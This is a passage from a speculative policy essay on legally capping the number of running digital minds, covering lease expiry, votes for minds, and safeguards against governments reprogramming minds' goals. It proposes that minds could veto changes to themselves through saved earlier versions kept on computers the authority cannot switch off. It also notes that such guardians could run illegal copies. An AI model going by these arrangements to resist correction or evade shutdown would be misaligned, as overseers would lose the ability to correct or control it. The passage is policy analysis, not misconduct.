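If minds cannot run without a lease, the expiry of the law that caps them would suspend them all, and no sensible legislature would let that happen. The runtime should therefore let existing minds continue without a lease once the law has expired. Hosts would then have a reason to stockpile chips and mind files as the expiry date approached, so enforcement would be weakest in the last few months. A government could defeat this arrangement with a software update that removed the expiry date, unless that update also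 needed five signatures.

### A vote for the minds

If only humans can vote on these rules, politicians have little reason to defend them when they become inconvenient. Giving digital minds a vote would help, but the authority would control which minds were running on election day. The electoral roll should therefore close well before the election, and suspended minds should be able to wake briefly to vote. New copies could share their family's vote.

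The new voters might abolish the cap, a risk that a democracy has to accept. They might equally make it too tight, because minds already running earn more when copies are scarce, while the minds that would gain most from a looser cap are in storage or do not exist yet.

A government could also alter the digital minds that vote. Bostrom and Shulman note that it may be possible to reprogram a digital mind's goals directly, and that governments might do so to instil loyalty. As one safeguard, they suggest letting an earlier saved version of the mind observe the effects of a change and approve or veto it. The mind could leave this version with a guardian of its choice, and the law could reserve a place under the cap for running it. The guardian would need a computer that the authority could not switch off, but a dishonest guardian could use it to run illegal copies.
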